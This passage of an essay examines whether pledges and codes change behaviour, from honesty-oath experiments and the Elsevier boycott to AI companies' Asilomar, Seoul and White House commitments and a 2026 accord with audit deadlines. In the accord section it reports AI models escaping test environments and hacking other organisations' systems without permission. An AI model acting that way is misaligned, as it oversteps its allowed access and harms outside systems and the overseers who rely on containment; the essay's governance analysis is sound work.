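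*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player could gain by sending another false information. The researchers offered some players a truth-telling oath to sign. Players who received the offer sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't. Selection can't explain the gap, because the comparison includes everyone who received the offer, whether or not they signed. Chance might explain it, since the result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance even on a lenient one-sided test (p = 0.07). The oath reduced selfish lies, which hurt the other player, by more than half, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

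The best evidence comes from a much larger experiment that Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues published in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. The team then had 21,506 people in the UK and the US play a game in which they earned income by sorting numbers and paid tax only on what they reported. Some took one of the oaths before reporting, and others took none.

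Ten of the 21 oaths led to a statistically significant increase in the share of income that people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. According to a summary by IESE, a Spanish business school, people reported 86% of their income overall, and the oaths raised the reported share by 3.9 points on average. That implies people reported roughly 82% without an oath, so the most effective oath cut the unreported share nearly in half.

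The most effective oath named the exact behaviour the task required, which was to report one's final income honestly. The second most effective stated that misreporting income was forbidden. According to IESE Insight, IESE Business School's magazine, the most effective oaths generally made it clearer what honesty meant in the situation.

This is more encouraging for people who write pledges than for people who write principles, which are usually much vaguer. Even the best oath worked only moderately well, and people took it just before they were tempted. Someone who signs a statement about AI may not face a relevant decision for years.

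Other research suggests we shouldn't expect large effects. Across the seven preregistered studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, written promises to be honest reduced dishonesty only slightly. The researchers suspect that the true effects in this field are smaller than those found in past decades.

### The boycott of Elsevier

Outside the laboratory, keeping a promise can mean giving up far more than a few dollars. In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the scientific publisher Elsevier on his blog, which led to a petition called the Cost of Knowledge. Nearly 16,000 researchers signed it, and over 80% of them pledged not to publish in Elsevier's journals. Signers could also pledge not to review papers or do editorial work for the journals.

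Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether people had kept the promise not to publish. They looked up about 500 signers in chemistry and about 500 in psychology, and sorted them by what they had done since signing:

| What the signer had done | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published in an Elsevier journal | 23% |
| Published nothing that the team could find | 19% |
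| Unknown, because the team couldn't identify the signer | 21% |

Among the signers who had published at all, 38% had broken their promise within about four years. Chemists did so more often than psychologists.

Some of the signers who published with Elsevier had reasonable excuses. In 65% of the chemistry cases and 46% of the psychology cases, the signer was neither the first nor the last author, so a colleague may have chosen the journal. Elsevier also owns journals, such as *Cell*, that aren't obviously Elsevier titles. On the other hand, Heyman and colleagues couldn't count papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected, and they gave signers the benefit of the doubt when the dates were unclear.

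The study measured how many signers kept the pledge, but it had no comparison group, so we don't know what the 62% who kept it would have done without it. Suppose 60% of similar researchers who never signed published with Elsevier in the same years. The rate among signers would then be 22 percentage points lower, although selection could explain some of that gap. If the rate for non-signers were also 38%, there would be no sign that the pledge had changed anything.

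Even so, more than a third of the signers who published broke a specific, public promise that they had volunteered to make. Heyman and colleagues compare the boycott to a social dilemma, in which each signer does best by publishing in a prestigious Elsevier journal while everyone else stays away. They thought a boycott would need support from universities or research funders to have a real impact. In 2015, for example, the association of Dutch universities asked journal editors to resign and soon reached an agreement with Elsevier on open access.

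### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, when the worst performers have the most to gain from signing. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry.

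Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no pollution targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to cut. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody outside the industry had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members of the programme.

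Large and well-known firms, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to join. So were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that these heavier polluters had the most to learn from other members, and that membership gave them some protection from critics and lawsuits.

Members did not go on to clean up faster than non-members. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. When King and Lenox compared the two groups, members improved significantly more slowly relative to their line of business. The researchers also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. The estimate still pointed towards slower improvement, but it was not statistically significant. This method relies only on the few firms that joined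 or left during the period.

It is therefore hard to say that the programme made its members worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may have helped in ways the emissions data couldn't show, such as by improving preparation for accidents or drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined.

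The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but probably not because of the programme. Only the comparison with non-members shows this. Without it, a spokesperson could have cited the drop as evidence that the programme worked.

### Having a code and enforcing it

The chemical companies had a detailed code that nobody enforced, and other research suggests that such codes seldom work. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work, and analysed having a code of conduct separately from enforcing one. Merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but strong enforcement was associated with fewer of them.

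The finding about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, as *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study, notes. Selection is a problem here too, because managers who enforce a code may also hire more honest people and set a better example. The later study found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, so the same policy may work better in some organisations than in others. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) also described the evidence on codes as mixed.

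In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that successful industry programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside inspectors. By the late 1990s Responsible Care was moving towards outside checks.

### Which promises changed behaviour?

A clear promise seems to help, and so does a real chance of paying for a breach, but few of these studies tested either feature on its own:

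| Promise or code | Did it name a specific act? | What would a breach cost? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM code of ethics | Mostly not | Nothing, as the decisions were imaginary | No detectable effect |
| Most effective honesty oath | Yes | Nothing | Reported income rose by 8.5 points |
| Elsevier boycott | Yes | At most some embarrassment | 38% of signers who published broke it; effect unknown |
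| Responsible Care | Yes, but without pollution targets | Expulsion in theory, but never in practice | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| IMF Article VIII | Yes | Lost credibility with investors | Some effect, of disputed size |

The evidence is strongest for specific wording, because Zickfeld's team tested different wordings in the same experiment. The evidence for penalties comes mostly from comparing organisations that differ in many other ways. The honesty oaths also show that a promise can have some effect without a penalty, at least when it is recent and keeping it requires little sacrifice.

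None of these groups is a perfect stand-in for AI researchers. The software developers have the most similar jobs, but they made hypothetical choices with nothing at stake. The people in the tax game faced a real temptation, but a very small one. They also decided alone and in private, whereas AI researchers work in teams and sign in public. Public promises may be harder to break because colleagues can see them, but none of these experiments tested that.

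The Elsevier signers are probably the best comparison for individual researchers. They signed under their own names, faced harm to their careers, and had to persuade co-authors over several years. An AI researcher who has promised not to work on a certain kind of system has a similar problem when a project changes direction or a better job comes up. But many AI researchers also have a manager who can assign them work, while most academics can choose where to send a paper.

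AI companies most resemble the chemical firms. They compete but share a reputation, so a disaster at one could bring regulation on all of them. The least careful company may therefore have the most to gain from signing the same principles as everyone else, particularly if outsiders can't tell the signatories apart.

The main difference is what outsiders can measure. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data because American law required factories to report it, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies don't have to report comparable yearly figures on how carefully they test their models.

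## Have AI signatories done what they signed?

Without comparable yearly figures, outsiders have to judge AI signatories by what companies publish, what journalists uncover and what employees say. Outsiders can catch some broken promises this way, but only when the promise was specific enough to tell whether it was kept.

Who made the promise also matters. A researcher can keep a personal pledge by turning down a project, but can't stop an employer from giving it to someone else. A chief executive who signs as an individual hasn't committed the company, although most readers will assume otherwise.

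### Race Avoidance and the race that followed

Under this Asilomar principle, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The signers included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. Dario Amodei, who had attended the conference, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

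None of this broke the principle. Despite its name, it allows labs to race as long as they cooperate on safety, and some labs have cooperated. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. By then, six companies had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on safety.

There is also evidence that companies have cut corners on safety. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published one the following month. OpenAI's case is more serious. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House accord in September 2026, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's *White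 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the security checks that followed were inadequate.

If that account is right, OpenAI cut corners in any ordinary sense of the phrase. But it is hard to say which signatory broke the principle. The Asilomar signatories are individuals, and Musk, who signed while he was OpenAI's co-chair, had left OpenAI about eight years earlier. He is much more clearly responsible for xAI, which he controlled, but a late report doesn't show that xAI skipped any tests.

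The signers who explained themselves in 2017 hadn't thought of the list of principles as a set of duties. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, said signing was a good thing to do if it could bring "slightly more attention to the problem" (Conn, 2017, *Stefano Ermon Interview*). Toby Walsh thought the list was imperfect but found it "hard to disagree with many of the principles" (Conn, 2017, *Toby Walsh Interview*). Neither described anything he would do differently after signing.

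Lab leaders have since described racing and safety as compatible aims. According to Duball, Amodei told reporters after signing the accord that everyone should cooperate to win the AI race "and win safely". Someone who holds that view can compete as hard as possible and still feel faithful to Race Avoidance. It is probably fair to say that some labs have partly followed the principle and that no one could be proven to have broken it.

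### The weapons pledge and Google's own rule

The 2018 weapons pledge is much easier to test. Signers promised not to support or be involved with lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without a human making the final decision. As Conn explained, the pledge did not cover the drones of the time, which people controlled, or systems that only defend against other weapons.

The organisations that signed came from 36 countries and included Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, the robot maker Clearpath Robotics and the European Association for AI. Many leaders also signed as individuals. The Next Web (2018) named all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), and Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* named Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google. Some of these people had earlier asked the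 United Nations to consider regulating autonomous weapons. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an article republished by the US defence information centre DSIAC, notes that this was the first time they had individually promised not to develop them.

The personal and corporate signatures bind different people. Hassabis was bound by both his own signature and DeepMind's. Dean promised only for himself, so Google's other engineers could work on such weapons without breaking his promise. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and is now Microsoft's AI chief. His promise still binds him, but it doesn't bind Microsoft.

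Thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018, a month before the pledge, the company published its own AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The rule on weapons was broader than the pledge because it also covered weapons under human control. But Google had written the rule by itself and could change it without anyone else's agreement.

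In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter that cited Google's AI principles and asked Google to end its military contracts. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded applications from those principles. Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles in a blog post the same day, citing global competition for leadership in AI and a more complicated geopolitical situation. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, supports national security.

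The removal didn't breach the 2018 pledge, because Google can work on weapons that a human operator controls, or advise an army on logistics, without working on lethal autonomous weapons. Google also didn't break its own rule, at least in the narrow sense, by deleting it. But anyone who had relied on the rule, such as an engineer who joined the company because of it, had good reason to feel let down. Hassabis is in a more awkward position because he is still personally bound by a pledge against one kind of weapon, yet he signed the argument for dropping a wider exclusion.

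It is hard to find out whether any signatory has broken the pledge itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts don't show that a company has helped build an autonomous weapon, and much of the detail is secret. To prove a breach, someone would have to find a weapon that kills without human approval and show that a signatory contributed to it.

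The word "support" is also unclear. A company might sell an army a general model that recognises vehicles in photographs, and the army might later connect it to a drone that fires on its own. The company would then have contributed to a lethal autonomous weapon, perhaps without knowing it. Signers would probably disagree about whether that counts as support.

Most signatories have not had to give up anything to keep the pledge. A university group that works on translation was never going to build a weapon, so its perfect record is very little evidence of the pledge's effect. Better evidence comes from the few signers that have both the skill to build a weapon and a customer for it.

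### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies made more detailed promises to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They committed to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders (red-teaming)
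- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their risks
- research the risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

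*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They gave each of the 16 companies one point or none per indicator, making 480 decisions in total. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

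The average score was 53%. Companies that signed earlier generally did better:

| Signed | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Adobe 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

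(The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

Apple had less time than the others, but the first two groups both had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher, but this is nearly the same comparison, because the Forum's six members are the first seven signatories except Inflection.

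Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws.

These scores measure what a company has shown in public, which can be different from what it has done. A company might guard its weights well and keep quiet about how, since a published description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues point out that the sixth commitment, on public reporting, is the only one in which the companies promised to publish information. A score of zero on any of the other seven is therefore poor evidence of a breach.

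A company that promised to report something publicly and doesn't report it fails to keep that promise. Even OpenAI, which had the highest score, fell short. The team couldn't find adequate reports on the limitations or suitable uses of OpenAI's flagship model. Apple was the only company that got no point for reporting unsuitable uses. These are the closest the audit came to finding breaches, although they depend on how much detail the scorers thought was enough.

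Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated content, because they had nothing to mark. This added four points out of 30, or 13 percentage points, to their scores. Every company also got a point for having a forum to share information, just because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The team found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there.

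Some promises were so vague that almost any activity could satisfy them. Companies had committed to "protecting children", for example. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers rewarded any constructive step, but they questioned whether such high-level commitments mean much.

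The July 2023 version was also narrow in scope. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Their main promise was to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each company had to define what level of risk it would find intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

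Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy of this kind, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments:

| Published | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| After it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
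| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

By METR's standard for what counts as a policy, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had one, and the other eight were ten months past the deadline. Missing it was a clear breach of a written commitment, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

xAI came close to joining them. In February 2025 it published a draft that covered only future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and finished the framework in August. A strict reader would say that a draft for models that don't exist yet isn't what the company promised.

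It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google said it was keeping them. Both sides could find support in the Seoul text, which requires openness about how companies carry out their frameworks but sets no date for it and allows them to withhold sensitive commercial information.

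Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

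Kaplan's explanation is partly reasonable, because if one careful lab stops, others may take its place. But the Seoul commitments made no exception for competitors' actions, and these companies signed them when competition was already intense. Both changes are hard to reconcile with the promise to stop if a model's risks are too high, but they may not breach it, because each company sets its own risk threshold and can change it.

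### Scientists who bound their own laboratories

Scientists who design proteins with AI launched a set of community commitments in March 2024, with more than 90 scientists already signed on. The commitments grew out of a meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led by David Baker. Some are as general as the Asilomar list, such as avoiding research that is likely to do more harm than good. But the signatories also made a more specific promise, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

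The DNA order is a good place for a safeguard. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and researchers usually do that by ordering DNA that encodes it and putting the DNA into cells. Someone who wanted to produce a new toxin would probably need DNA from a supplier, who could refuse to fill the order.

The signers also had unusual control over whether they kept their word. A professor who runs a laboratory decides where it buys DNA, so one who signs a pledge can change what the whole laboratory does. An engineer at an AI company who signs a pledge about safety testing usually cannot decide how the company does that testing.

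With the laboratories' help, an auditor could check compliance fairly easily by taking a random sample of each laboratory's DNA orders and comparing the suppliers with a list of those that screen. But the orders aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how many signers have complied.

Most signatories probably have, because the promise was easy to keep. The big suppliers had been screening orders for years, and their trade association said that its members accounted for about 80% of the market. If laboratories chose suppliers in proportion to market share, about 80% of orders would go to companies that screen even if nobody had signed. An audit that found signatories placing 85% of their orders with such companies would show only a small difference from that baseline.

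The signers' promise also relied on screening that had gaps. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that it had used AI to redesign known toxins and that many of the designs got past suppliers' screening software. The team had warned the suppliers before publishing, and updated software caught most of the designs. A signer in 2024 could have bought only from suppliers that screened orders and still have received something dangerous by mistake. The work fits the community's separate commitment to improve screening, but it began in 2023, so the commitments can't have prompted it.

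### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of September 2026 is the newest test for the largest companies. Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They signed for their companies, which therefore can't dismiss the promises as an executive's private opinion.

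Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These incidents gave the companies a new reason to promise better controls, and in the accord they said they would ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

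The accord itself contained no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the companies on 3 December. The deadlines they agreed on appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
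| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates had passed by 6 December 2026, so nobody could yet have broken or fully kept the timetable. The companies include SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns.

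The first three items will be easy to check if the companies announce what they have done. The last is weaker, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and doesn't has arguably still kept its word. The White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the same cautious verb. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first findings a year later and still have met every deadline.

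The accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent or qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or limit the audit to a few harmless questions. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap.

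According to Duball, President Trump told reporters that it was very hard for someone to come in and examine such complex models. He and the companies were nevertheless promising that auditors would do that. Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called the accord a start.

Other recent texts are even harder to assess. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed with the government on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules were secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the companies follow them.

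In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on human-centred AI. LaCasse explains in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference organisation, drafted them after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. It is too early to judge whether the signatories have complied.

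### Did the texts cause any of this?

To show that signing made a company keep a promise, someone would need to know what the company was doing before it signed, what similar companies did without signing, and what other pressures it faced to do the same thing.

The Seoul commitments come closest to passing this test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so signing can't have caused them to. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. Three large companies are unlikely to have finished such documents so close together by chance, so the commitments very probably affected the timing, and perhaps whether some of the companies wrote a framework at all.

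The comparison with other companies supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. All twelve companies on METR's list had joined the Seoul commitments. But companies that already planned to write a framework had little reason not to sign, and were more likely to do so than companies without such plans.

Later frameworks will be harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments, because California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. The effect of the DNA commitments is also hard to isolate. In April 2024, a month after they launched, the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. A year later the Trump administration ordered officials to rewrite the policy. A laboratory that used only screened suppliers in 2025 could have been keeping its promise, preparing for a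 funder's rule or ordering from its usual supplier.

There is hardly any evidence on whether the 2023 White House commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored companies once, after they had signed, and had no scores for earlier years or for companies that never signed, so their audit can't show whether OpenAI's 83% was an improvement. In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information. But the companies' own accounts don't show which steps they took because of the commitments.

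Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet it and what they changed because of it. Companies would be tempted to give the commitment too much credit, so internal records would be better evidence. Minutes or emails might show, for example, that managers delayed a model release planned for May because a safety lead cited the Seoul framework. The OpenAI emails described by the New York Times suggest how revealing such records can be, although they concerned a safety check that went wrong.

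The accord offers a better chance than most to test whether signing changes what companies do, because its deadlines had not yet passed in early December 2026. Researchers could record which of the six companies already had an internal safety team or an outside auditor in September, before they signed. A company that had both would have to do very little to meet the December deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, didn't sign. If they hire outside auditors on the same schedule, customers and the fear of regulation would be a more likely explanation than the accord. If only the signatories do, the accord will be at least part of the reason.

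## What gives a written principle force?

The White House accord's December deadline for hiring an auditor makes it easy to check whether a company has kept its promise. But the deadline doesn't give anyone the power to enforce that promise, and no court can fine a company for breaking it.

### From a sentence to a rule

Breaking a written principle costs someone only if four things happen:

- People can tell from the wording that the conduct breaks the principle.
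- Somebody finds out about the conduct.
- Somebody with standing objects. Standing is a recognised right to complain and get an answer, such as a reviewer has over a paper or a regulator has over a bank.
- The objection leads to a sanction, which could be anything from lost reputation to a legal penalty.

Suppose a company can save $3 million by skipping its safety tests, and the penalty for skipping them is $10 million. The wording has an 80% chance of clearly covering the case, and each of the three later steps has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The company's chance of paying is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, so the average penalty is $1 million. If an inspector sees every test, the average rises to $2 million, which is still less than the company saves. If the inspector must also object to every breach, it rises to $4 million, and running the tests is cheaper.

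Public statements on AI have failed at different steps. The Race Avoidance principle fails at the first because its wording is vague, and the 2018 weapons pledge fails at the second because of military secrecy. The Seoul deadline failed at the third because nobody had the job of objecting when companies missed it.

People also keep promises because they think they should, as the honesty oaths showed, so a principle that fails at every step can still have some effect. The steps matter most when breaking the principle is profitable.

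### Rewriting a principle until someone can check it

The Asilomar principle on risk is a good one to try to turn into a rule. Under it, AI risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told Conn (2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*) that this sounded great but that a lot depended on the word "commensurate".

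Lin imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. With eight billion people, that comes to 80 expected deaths. A flaw in a medical AI that has a 10% chance of killing 100 people comes to 10. Someone who compares expected deaths would put eight times as much effort into the remote catastrophe, while someone who compares probabilities would fix the medical flaw first. The phrase "expected impact" suggests comparing expected deaths, but many signers probably never did this calculation, and Lin worried that huge numbers would distort it.

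Here are three rewrites, each stricter than the last. The numbers of supporters are invented, and only their direction matters:

| Version | Text | What an outsider could check | Supporters out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Efforts to reduce AI risks must be commensurate with their expected impact. | Almost nothing | 95 |
| Says who must act, and when | Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must publish an assessment of catastrophic risks and reduce them in proportion. | Whether the assessment exists | 80 |
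| Adds a test | The developer must test whether the model helps biology graduates plan the production of a listed pathogen. It must not release the model if they score over 20 points higher than graduates using only a search engine. | Whether the reported score is below the limit | 50 |
| Adds a checker and a penalty | A government-approved auditor must run the test and publish the score. A developer that releases a model without a passing score must withdraw it and pay 2% of its annual revenue. | Whether the developer broke the rule | 30 |

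The first rewrite loses the support of people who think the duty belongs to whoever uses the model, or who worry about small developers. The second loses people who want a different limit, or who care more about cyberattacks than pathogens. The third loses people who distrust the government or the auditors, as well as companies that might have to pay.

Some of those who leave want a tougher rule. Even if 60 of the 100 want a binding limit, a particular limit may get only 30 votes because the other 30 think it is too lax. The final version is also much narrower than the original, since a model could pass the pathogen test and still be dangerous in other ways.

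In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of technology at Oxford, gave a reason to expect this loss of support. He argued that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the rules people derive from it, because somebody has to make a new value judgement at each stage and defend it separately.

A text can add some detail without losing support. The experts in the 2023 survey on AI labs rarely disagreed with the proposed practices, many of which were more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. But they were only giving opinions and did not agree to any penalty. Support probably falls most when a text sets a number or gives someone power over the signers.

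### What medicine has that AI lacks

At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by 2019. A review found that many of them had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and treat people justly. Mittelstadt thought this resemblance gave AI principles more credibility than they deserved, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

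| | Medicine | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common aim | Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first | Companies' main duty is to their shareholders |
| A professional history | Standards that doctors have developed over centuries | Short codes with little specific advice |
| Ways to apply principles | Ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases | Methods tested mostly in universities |
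| Accountability | Malpractice suits and the loss of a licence | At worst, expulsion from a professional body, which doesn't stop anyone working |

He anticipated the objection that hospitals and drug companies also need money, and answered that strict regulation limits what they can do to get it. In AI, he wrote, signing a vague code "costs developers nothing" but can immediately make them look more trustworthy. He also cited evidence that codes do little without enforcement, including the ACM experiment.

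Lin thought it would be very hard to impose a code of ethics on programmers. Architects, teachers and lawyers need training and a licence, but anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, whether they work at Google or at home. He still signed the Asilomar list because he thought it usefully combined the many earlier sets of principles. He considered principles much better than nothing, but thought society would be in for "a rough ride" if they were its main defence.

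Medicine didn't start out with these advantages, so AI may simply be at an earlier stage. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847, when few US states effectively licensed doctors, so the code came before much of what later gave it force. Some of the biggest changes followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since medicine took more than a century, and the Belmont Report came only after Congress passed a law creating the commission that wrote it.

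Another reply is that rules can bind companies without creating a profession. Food inspectors, for example, don't need to decide who counts as a cook. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a regulator could inspect those companies without licensing every programmer. Mittelstadt would probably agree, because he wanted an ethics of AI businesses as well as licences for people who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Inspections would address much of Lin's worry about the largest developers, but not the worry about the many people who modify open models at home.

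A community without licences can also control something else its members want. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, discuss this kind of "governance from within". Their example is the NeurIPS conference, which can refuse to publish a paper.

### How NeurIPS turned a norm into a requirement

In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed that reviewers should expect papers to discuss the harms of research as well as its benefits. Two years later NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, positive and negative. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the question didn't apply.

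*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Only about 10% of the papers opted out, and even among theory papers, 75% attempted a statement. This was a big change for a field whose most influential papers had hardly ever mentioned harm.

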